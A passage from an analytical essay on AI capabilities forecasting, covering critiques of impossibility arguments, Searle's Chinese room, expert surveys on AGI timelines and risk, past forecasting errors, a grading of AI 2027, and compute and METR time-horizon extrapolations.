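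Guerzhoy shows that, as a result, the proof works just as well for the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures, as it does for human behaviour. It would then show that no machine can learn to sort those pictures, although a neural network did so in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no method can learn everything that a fast program can do, which theorists had known since the 1980s. Their reasoning is like calling one puzzle unsolvable because puzzles of that type are hard in general.

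Repairing the proof would be difficult because someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that it is hard to learn. One idea is that people can carry out any procedure, including ones that scramble their results, so some human behaviour must be hard to learn. But people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper, and a procedure is easier to learn when the working is visible. Another obstacle is that every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because their bias suits images of that kind. Whether some design suits human behaviour equally well is an empirical question. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved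 human-level AI inevitable. His rebuttal has since appeared in the journal that published the original article.

Two other problems would remain even if someone repaired the proof. First, intractability describes how difficulty grows as situations get larger without limit, but human situations have a limited size. Second, the theorem is about imitating people, and machines can surpass people without imitating them. Chess programs that beat every grandmaster do not play like grandmasters, and AlphaZero learned from no human games. Similarly, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be recognised without any human examples of one.

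Some critics go further and say that no feasible process at all could produce human-level language. Guerzhoy argues in a later article that physical processes on Earth did produce creatures that talk, so if the problem is intractable unless P = NP, then either something astronomically unlikely happened here or P = NP. The latter would mean that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution, it can also quickly find one, which most theorists doubt. Shulman and Bostrom raised the possibility of such an unlikely event in evolution, so accepting that explanation is not absurd, but critics who rely on it should say so.

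Theoretical hardness has also been a poor guide to practice. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, AI and other advances have delivered most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while secret codes remain unbroken. The intractability argument still gives a reason not to call it inevitable that machines will surpass human abilities. Learning works when the data have a structure that suits the learner, and nobody can prove in advance that every human ability has such a structure.

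### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's argument differs from all of these, because he lets the machine perform perfectly. His person with the rulebook, who gives flawless replies in Chinese without understanding any of them, is there to support one premise of a short argument:

1. A computer program handles symbols only by their form.
2. A mind has thoughts that are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their form is never enough to make them about anything.
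4. So running a program is never enough to have a mind.

The most common reply to Searle, the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. The system would then be entirely inside the person, who would still not understand any Chinese. Defenders say there would then be two minds in one head, and the English-speaking one could not tell whether the other understood. Searle found this absurd. But his case depends on our intuition about the room, which is hard to picture accurately. If a language model does 100 billion multiplications for each word, a person doing one a second would take about 3,200 years per word, and few people have reliable intuitions about a conversation that slow.

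According to the robot reply, a program shut in a room has no contact with the things its words refer to, but if the computer were put in a robot that could see a hamburger and pick it up, its word for "hamburger" would have a meaning. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The person inside would follow rules for those as well, without knowing that some of them came from a camera and others moved an arm. This is a decent answer if meaning has to be present to the person in the room, but a weak one if meaning consists in the right connections between a system and the world, as many philosophers believe, because the robot has those connections.

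Searle also pointed out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, and asked why a simulated mind should think. Rapaport responds that some simulations are the real thing, especially when the thing simulated processes information. For example, a simulated calculator gives real sums. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like a storm or more like arithmetic, and neither side has a way to settle it.

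Searle believed that a machine could have a mind. Rapaport quotes his remark that "our bodies with our brains are . . . machines". Searle thought that brains understand because of their particular causal powers. He accepted that an artificial object with the same powers would understand too, and denied only that a program could confer them.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had made a similar demand in 1949, when he said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person. In ordinary life we politely assume that everyone does. Turing's reply shows that we lack a test for thinking, in machines or in each other, but not that a machine which appears to think really does.

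It is risky to predict what machines can do from a claim about what they can understand. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument like Searle's, that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning because text contains only the form of language. They also gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals", which it got wrong, and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, released the same year, could do simple sums. Guerzhoy recounts the episode and treats the two claims separately, since the failed prediction does not refute the argument about meaning.

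The same separation applies to the proofs of 2026. They refute the claim that a machine cannot do original mathematics without understanding, unless the machine that produced them does understand. Searle never made that claim, and he could point to the Lean program that checked the Riemann proof. It gave the right verdict on 17 million lines, and hardly anyone believes it understood any of them. Claude is a much stronger candidate for understanding, because it can explain a step, answer questions about it and suggest another route, which is how we usually judge whether a student has understood. But Searle described the Chinese room as able to do all of that too, so better answers could never change his mind.

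## What researchers have predicted, and how it turned out

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark fifty years since the summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. In a poll there, 123 attendees answered a question about when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said "never" and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years.

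In later surveys, the share of respondents who say "never" measures disagreement about whether machines will surpass human abilities, and the median date shows when respondents expect it to happen.

### How many say "never"

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, people from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in AI. In all, 170 of 549 people replied. They estimated when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than any of the four thresholds in the earlier table. Respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and could tick "never" for each.

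About 4% of respondents ticked "never" for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of managing most professions, so they saw at least a 50% chance that machines never would. For the 90% year, 16.5% ticked "never", so they saw at least a 10% chance that machines never would. In the earlier formula, these answers correspond to q values of at least 0.5 and at least 0.1.

The fall from 41% to 4% exaggerates how far opinion moved in six years, because the two surveys asked different questions of different people. Someone who doubts that a machine could ever feel anything might say that machines will never match every aspect of human intelligence, yet still expect them to do most jobs. In the later survey, 72 of the 170 replies came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, and few people would attend one if they thought such intelligence was impossible.

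The largest series of surveys does not show how many researchers think machines will never surpass human abilities. The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 60, and the analysts fit a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to them. Every gamma curve rises toward 100%, so the curve represents a researcher's 40% chance of "never" as a very late date. The published median therefore assumes that machines will eventually surpass human abilities.

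LEAP, the regular expert panel, asks for the two numbers separately. In April and May 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The other 20% covers AGI that never arrives, AGI that arrives after 2100, and machines that the panel cannot agree about. The experts were also predicting their colleagues' opinions, which differs from predicting whether AGI will exist. An earlier LEAP report did not clearly separate the two, and the institute corrected it after a critic objected.

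Two other polls are easy to misread as doubts that AGI is possible. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Like LeCun's view, that is a judgement about one method, and someone who holds it can still be certain that another will work. In a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but Playtech reports that only 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it.

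### How the median date has moved

The Expert Survey's main question is about when HLMI will arrive. The median date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then quickly moved earlier. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues later cleaned the data again and got 2060.

| Survey | Respondents | Threshold | "Never" | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 2006 | 123 conference attendees | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% | More than 50 years away |
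| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31% of those invited) | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 4% for the 50% year | 2040 |
| Expert Survey, 2016 | 352 (21%) | HLMI | Method cannot show it | 2061 |
| Expert Survey, 2022 | 738 (17%) | HLMI | Method cannot show it | 2060 |
| Expert Survey, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | Method cannot show it | 2047 |
| Expert Survey, December 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | HLMI | Method cannot show it | 2042 |
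| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475, mostly academics | AGI by scaling current methods | No figure | No figure |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Panel of experts | Panel agrees that LEAP's AGI exists | 20% chance that it does not happen before 2100 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | Well-trained person's level on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 3.9% | Three to five years away |

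Predictions of human-level AI deserve suspicion if the predicted date keeps getting later as time passes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions going back to 1950 and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. The Expert Survey's 2024 median of 18 years falls within that range. But the survey's expected wait was 45 years in 2016, so it shrank by 27 years in eight years, and the predicted date moved earlier.

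That could mean researchers kept underreacting to progress, in which case the next survey will probably bring the date forward again. A forecaster who had considered all the evidence would be about equally likely to move the date earlier or later. But three moves in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in four, and the first was tiny, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of underreaction. The large move also had an obvious cause, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

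Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less than their forecast for HLMI. In both 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked the same 32 questions about when AI would manage specific tasks, such as folding laundry. The predicted dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. On average they moved one year earlier, while the date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about AI in general more than about what it would be able to do next.

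LEAP's date needs adjusting before it can be compared with the others. Its median year of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, which the experts give an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8 = 0.625). The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. This is fifteen years later than the 2024 survey's date for HLMI, although LEAP's AGI is in most respects the easier target, with no physical work and a looser limit on cost. Some of the difference presumably comes from the panel's membership, which includes economists and policy researchers, and some from the time a majority would take to agree.

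### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

In the 2024 survey, researchers who answered about full automation of labour gave a median date 56 years later than those who answered about HLMI. The gap was about 70 years in 2023 and exceeded 60 in earlier rounds. The survey team assigns people to the two questions at random, so the groups should hold the same opinions. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possibilities.

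Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, so people answering the others may have had wars and bans in mind. If the yearly chance is constant and the median is 18 years away, the earlier formula gives about a 94% chance of HLMI within 74 years. For disruption to lower that to 50%, respondents would have to see a 47% chance that something stops AI progress for good, which few of them can have meant.

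The preceding questions look like a better explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will be less ready to say that machines will soon do every job, whereas someone asked about "every task" may never think of the hardest one.

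Respondents may also have misread the question. Both definitions say to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption, but "full automation of labour" sounds like a world in which people have stopped working. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, wrongly states that the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. A researcher filling in a survey for $50 could make the same mistake.

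Whatever the cause, quoting either date alone is misleading. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 data by combining both kinds of answer, and recommends reporting a range: a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents the forecasts more honestly than "2047" alone, but combining the answers doesn't show which group understood the question.

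### Who answers, and how the answers are combined

Researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Expert Survey asks half its respondents for the years by which the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the median wait was 17 years with the first form and 34 with the second, so someone could have cited the same survey for either 2040 or 2057. The survey team has no evidence about which form is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

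The result also depends on how the forecasts are combined. Suppose three researchers use the earlier formula with no chance of "never", and yearly chances of 10%, 5% and 0.5%. Their medians are about 7, 14 and 138 years away. The middle value is 14 years and the average is 53. The Expert Survey instead averages the three curves and finds where the averaged curve crosses 50%, which gives 17 years. This seems sensible, because it includes the third researcher's doubts without letting one very large number dominate. But 14, 53 and 17 are all defensible summaries of the same opinions.

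Critics often point to the surveys' low response rates. In 2024 the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,052 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get a response rate of about 10%, and that a rival survey of AI researchers got 4%. The low rate matters mainly if people who fear AI are more likely to reply. To limit this bias, the invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress". In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best check is to look only at respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something comparable was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

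Differences between groups shift the results a little. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they were only a tenth of those invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than others and expected HLMI 11 years sooner, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the team draws its list. This bias is harder to measure. Their views seem to differ from those of academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Severin Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company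 researchers were. Adding more company staff would probably make the median forecast earlier. It is less clear whether the forecast would be more accurate, since company staff see unpublished results but also chose to work there and often own shares.

Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill at forecasting. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, likewise says that a specialist in one kind of algorithm may not be good at judging trends across the field. This is a fair reason to consult superforecasters too, though their record on AI, described below, is worse than the researchers'.

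### Whether researchers expect good or harm

The same people have also been asked whether the outcome would be good or bad, and most see some chance of both. Müller and Bostrom asked for the chances of five outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average for existential catastrophe was 24% among people from the conferences on general intelligence and 8% among the most cited authors.

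In the 2023 Expert Survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Knowing that a researcher is an optimist therefore doesn't tell us much about what they fear. Two people may both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and disagree about whether that is encouraging.

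By December 2024, respondents' median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 10%. The mean was higher, about 18%, because some people gave very large numbers. About half of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median on the same question had been 5% a year earlier, but that doubling may overstate the change. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share change their answers.

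These figures cover disempowerment as well as death, and they have no deadline. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts about a narrower outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. For the experts, whether to welcome such machines therefore depends partly on when they arrive, because fast progress leaves governments less time to adapt.

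Other panels give higher numbers because they count smaller disasters. MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI, and the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). That study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, while LEAP's median expert gave 0.08% to 1% for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year. The two panels may hardly disagree, since they were estimating the chances of very different events.

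The general expectation is still mildly hopeful. In LEAP, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. Most experts (68.4%) agree with the public that people will become worse at forming meaningful relationships. Researchers in the 2024 survey split almost evenly on what pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

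*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objects that extinction figures are guesses presented as measurements. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter, accept forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. But they argue that no validated model supports the extinction figures, so a government that restricted people's freedom because of them could not explain its reasons. AI Impacts concedes that its figures are rough, but replies that every policy relies on some guess about the future, and that guesses by thousands of well-informed people are often better than unstated ones.

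80,000 Hours makes a related point about early AGI, arguing that if 30% of experts said your aeroplane was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, you would not board just because they disagreed. The analogy works if the experts have some way of inspecting the plane, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. They have a stronger case when it comes to exact numbers, since nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. But the surveys do show that the worry isn't limited to a few outsiders, which is the main point AI Impacts uses them to make.

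### Predictions that came too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. It took forty years for a computer to beat the world chess champion. Programs proved some new theorems in the twentieth century, but none as famous as the 2026 results. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they still cannot.

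Good, who described the intelligence explosion in the same year, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so his case is weaker evidence than Simon's.

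In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. No program did this reliably in 2000, but GPT-4.5 did so easily in a test reported in 2025. Turing's forecast was off by perhaps twenty years.

These early forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate from. Simon had seen a program prove simple theorems in logic and assumed the same approach would work for the rest of human thought. It didn't, as Dreyfus pointed out at the time. But the chess machine Simon predicted did arrive, only later than he expected.

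More recent optimists had data but were still wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. The same year, Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen.

### Predictions that came too late

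Some early predictions about Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, made the opposite error and overestimated how long machines would take. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for one to beat people at Go. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that beating a top professional without a handicap might take ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, nineteen years after Hut's prediction and less than two years after Coulom's.

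The largest recent forecasting error was in mathematics. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with unpublished answers, and the best models solved under 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest problems for several years at least. The best score rose to 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

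Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, scores his own forecasts along with the rest of the panel's. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did, and 97% in 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027.

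The 2024 Expert Survey did worse. Its median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. The survey's answers are also hard to reconcile. Between 2023 and 2024, the date for HLMI moved five years earlier, while the date for the mathematical problem moved about four years later. By 2024, researchers expected machines to do every task better than human workers twelve years before they solved a famous problem. That is possible, since human mathematicians rarely solve such problems either, but twelve years would be a surprisingly long time for thousands of copies of such a machine working without rest.

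Other forecasts were too slow by smaller amounts. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026 LEAP asked for predictions of the longest time horizon that METR, an evaluation group, would measure on software tasks by the end of the year, at 80% success. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd says they had passed $100 billion by July.

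Superforecasters have good general records, but Todd thinks they and the public underestimated AI most over the eighteen months to October 2026. In his view, experts did somewhat better and company leaders were a little too optimistic. If a company leader said something would happen in six months, six to eighteen months was a good guess. Todd thinks his own main mistake was assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade.

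There are reasons to discount this a little. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he has argued since March 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility. AI also improved on benchmarks, mathematical proofs and time horizons together for the same reasons, so five misses in the same direction are closer to one or two independent mistakes. Todd and other forecasters who expected little effect on the economy as a whole by now were right. His estimate of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

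### Grading *AI 2027*

The most detailed public forecast of recent years is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its month-by-month scenario, companies fully automate coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

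Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026, with more data, about 75%. Todd, using a later analysis from the project, says 70% to 90%. The result again depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging within each category first gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the first method, which made their predictions look less accurate.

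Forecasts were most clearly too fast for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Forecasters in a separate survey also predicted too much progress, expecting 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. Faults in the test may explain some of the shortfall, since OpenAI's audit found that many of the remaining problems had tests that rejected correct programs. *AI 2027* was also too fast on company valuations, which reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, and on how much AI was speeding up AI research.

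It underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion. In the story, the largest AI company had revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as the project's own model predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure seems the fairer measure of the forecast because readers in 2025 saw the graph.

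*AI 2027* also describes the most likely course of events, not the median, and the two can differ greatly. If an event that hasn't happened yet has a 5% chance of happening each year, the median is about 14 years away, but the most likely year is the first, because the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened already. A story built from the most likely next steps will therefore tend to place events earlier than the median, and a pace of 75% is a good result for such a story.

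Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and then back to 2027. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had slipped to 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In November Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes this remark among several alarming ones.

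### What errors in both directions imply

Some past forecasts were too early and others too late, but these errors don't imply that today's median is about right, because different people made them in different periods. Simon's forecasts were too early because he extrapolated from a few early successes. The recent errors came from researchers watching the methods that now exist, who mostly predicted dates that were too late. The recent record is much the better guide to what current methods will do in the next two or three years, and it favours moving dates earlier.

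That advice applies better to some kinds of task than others. The forecasts that were too late concern board games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and a system can practise easily. Forecasts about driverless cars and radiologists, which were too early, involve the physical world and institutions that have to trust the machine. HLMI requires both kinds of ability. A researcher whose forecast for mathematics was thirty years too late has little reason to make their forecast for electricians thirty years earlier.

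Researchers have erred in both directions, which is also a reason to give wider ranges. Simon allowed ten years for chess and it took forty, four times as long. Coulom allowed ten years for Go and it took less than two, under a fifth as long. People remember these cases because they are extreme, and *AI 2027* was off by a factor of only about 1.5 even on its harsher grade. But if the 2024 survey's estimate of 18 years were off by a factor of four either way, the date could fall anywhere from the middle of 2029 to 2096. Past predictions have not been accurate enough to justify planning only for 2042.

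Past predictions have been a better guide to what machines would eventually do than to when they would do it. Simon's chess champion and Turing's conversational machine arrived later than predicted, and Hut's Go player arrived much sooner. A prediction that a machine will never do something can be refuted by one success, but no number of years without one can confirm it. A list of refuted "nevers" therefore proves less than it seems to, because the true ones can never be counted as successes. Simon's forecast that machines would do any work a man can do has not yet come true, 41 years after its deadline.

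## How dates are calculated, and why they differ

Surveys collect dates without showing how anyone arrived at them. Some forecasters do the calculation in public instead. They pick a quantity that has been growing steadily, decide what value it would need for machines to match people at some threshold, and extend the trend until it gets there. If the quantity is now X, the target is X*, and it doubles every d months, the wait is

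T = d × log₂(X*/X).

Forecasters disagree about all three inputs. They also have to assume that the trend reaches the target, so the calculation cannot be used to estimate q, the chance that machines never surpass us.

### Comparing compute with the brain

The oldest calculations extend the growth in computer speed to estimate when a computer will match the human brain. In 1988 Moravec, the roboticist behind the paradox about robots, estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10 trillion calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by about 2030. Later, explaining his reasoning more fully, he raised the estimate to 100 trillion. A vision program would need about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and movement as fast as the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He multiplied that by 100,000,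 roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He predicted that a machine would pass for a person in conversation by 2029.

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived early, when Japan's Earth Simulator passed his 1988 figure in 2002. But scientists used the computer to model the climate, and nobody had a program that would have made it intelligent. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to account for the missing program in a 2020 report. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a machine, since training is how engineers now get their most capable programs.

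Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. A person has lived about 10^9 seconds by age 32, so learning as much as one person does would take about 10^24 operations. Repeating the work of every animal brain in evolutionary history would take about 10^41. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which she based on how much compute neural networks need as they grow. She also assumed that spending would rise, chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. Her median date for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

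The least certain step is inferring how much computation a machine needs from how much a brain uses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. That is twenty times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, yet GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs. This doesn't refute Cotra, who gave the lifetime figure little weight, but it leaves a range from 10^24 to 10^41 operations, which would take 28 years to cross if training compute grew fourfold a year. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use their operations so differently that a count for one is no guide to the other.

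Compute is still worth tracking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the policy institute RAND, counts compute trends among the inputs with predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. Models built around compute now mostly give dates in the 2030s.

### Extending the length of tasks

Time horizons come closer to measuring work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It has over a hundred such tasks, and it runs each model six times on each of them. It then fits a curve, which one can write as

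p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is 50%), and b measures how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 0.25^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Anthropic's Mythos preview model, about 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, imply that b is about 0.84.

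A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. AI agents usually take much less time, since they are several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon has about an even chance of success across such tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

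Suppose a forecaster starts from 6 hours, the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. To reach a work-year of 2,000 hours, about 333 times as long, the horizon has to double 8.4 times. That takes 34 months if each doubling takes 4 months, roughly the pace since 2024, and 59 months if each takes 7, the average from 2019 to early 2025. Reaching a work-month of 167 hours takes only 4.8 doublings, or 19 months at the faster pace.

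A newer starting figure changes the date less than one might expect. As of May 2026, METR's highest published figure was 16 hours, for the Mythos preview, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable with those tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, recounts that Todd estimated 30 to 40 hours for November by converting Anthropic's internal benchmark scores into task lengths. The table uses 35 hours.

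| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours, December 2025 | 8.4 | October 2028 | November 2030 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 35 hours, November 2026 | 5.8 | October 2028 | April 2030 |

The dates at the faster pace hardly move because horizons kept doubling about every four months, so the later start and the shorter wait cancel out. Todd's figure is not an independent check, though, because converting benchmark scores to horizons assumes that the old link between them still holds.

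Errors in the starting figure can also be large. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it would reach 2,000 hours in 35 months from the low end of that range and in 20 months from the high end. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. The hardest tasks also have the least reliable human completion times. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other times.

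The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at the faster pace. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested bias is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

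#### The target and the shape of the curve

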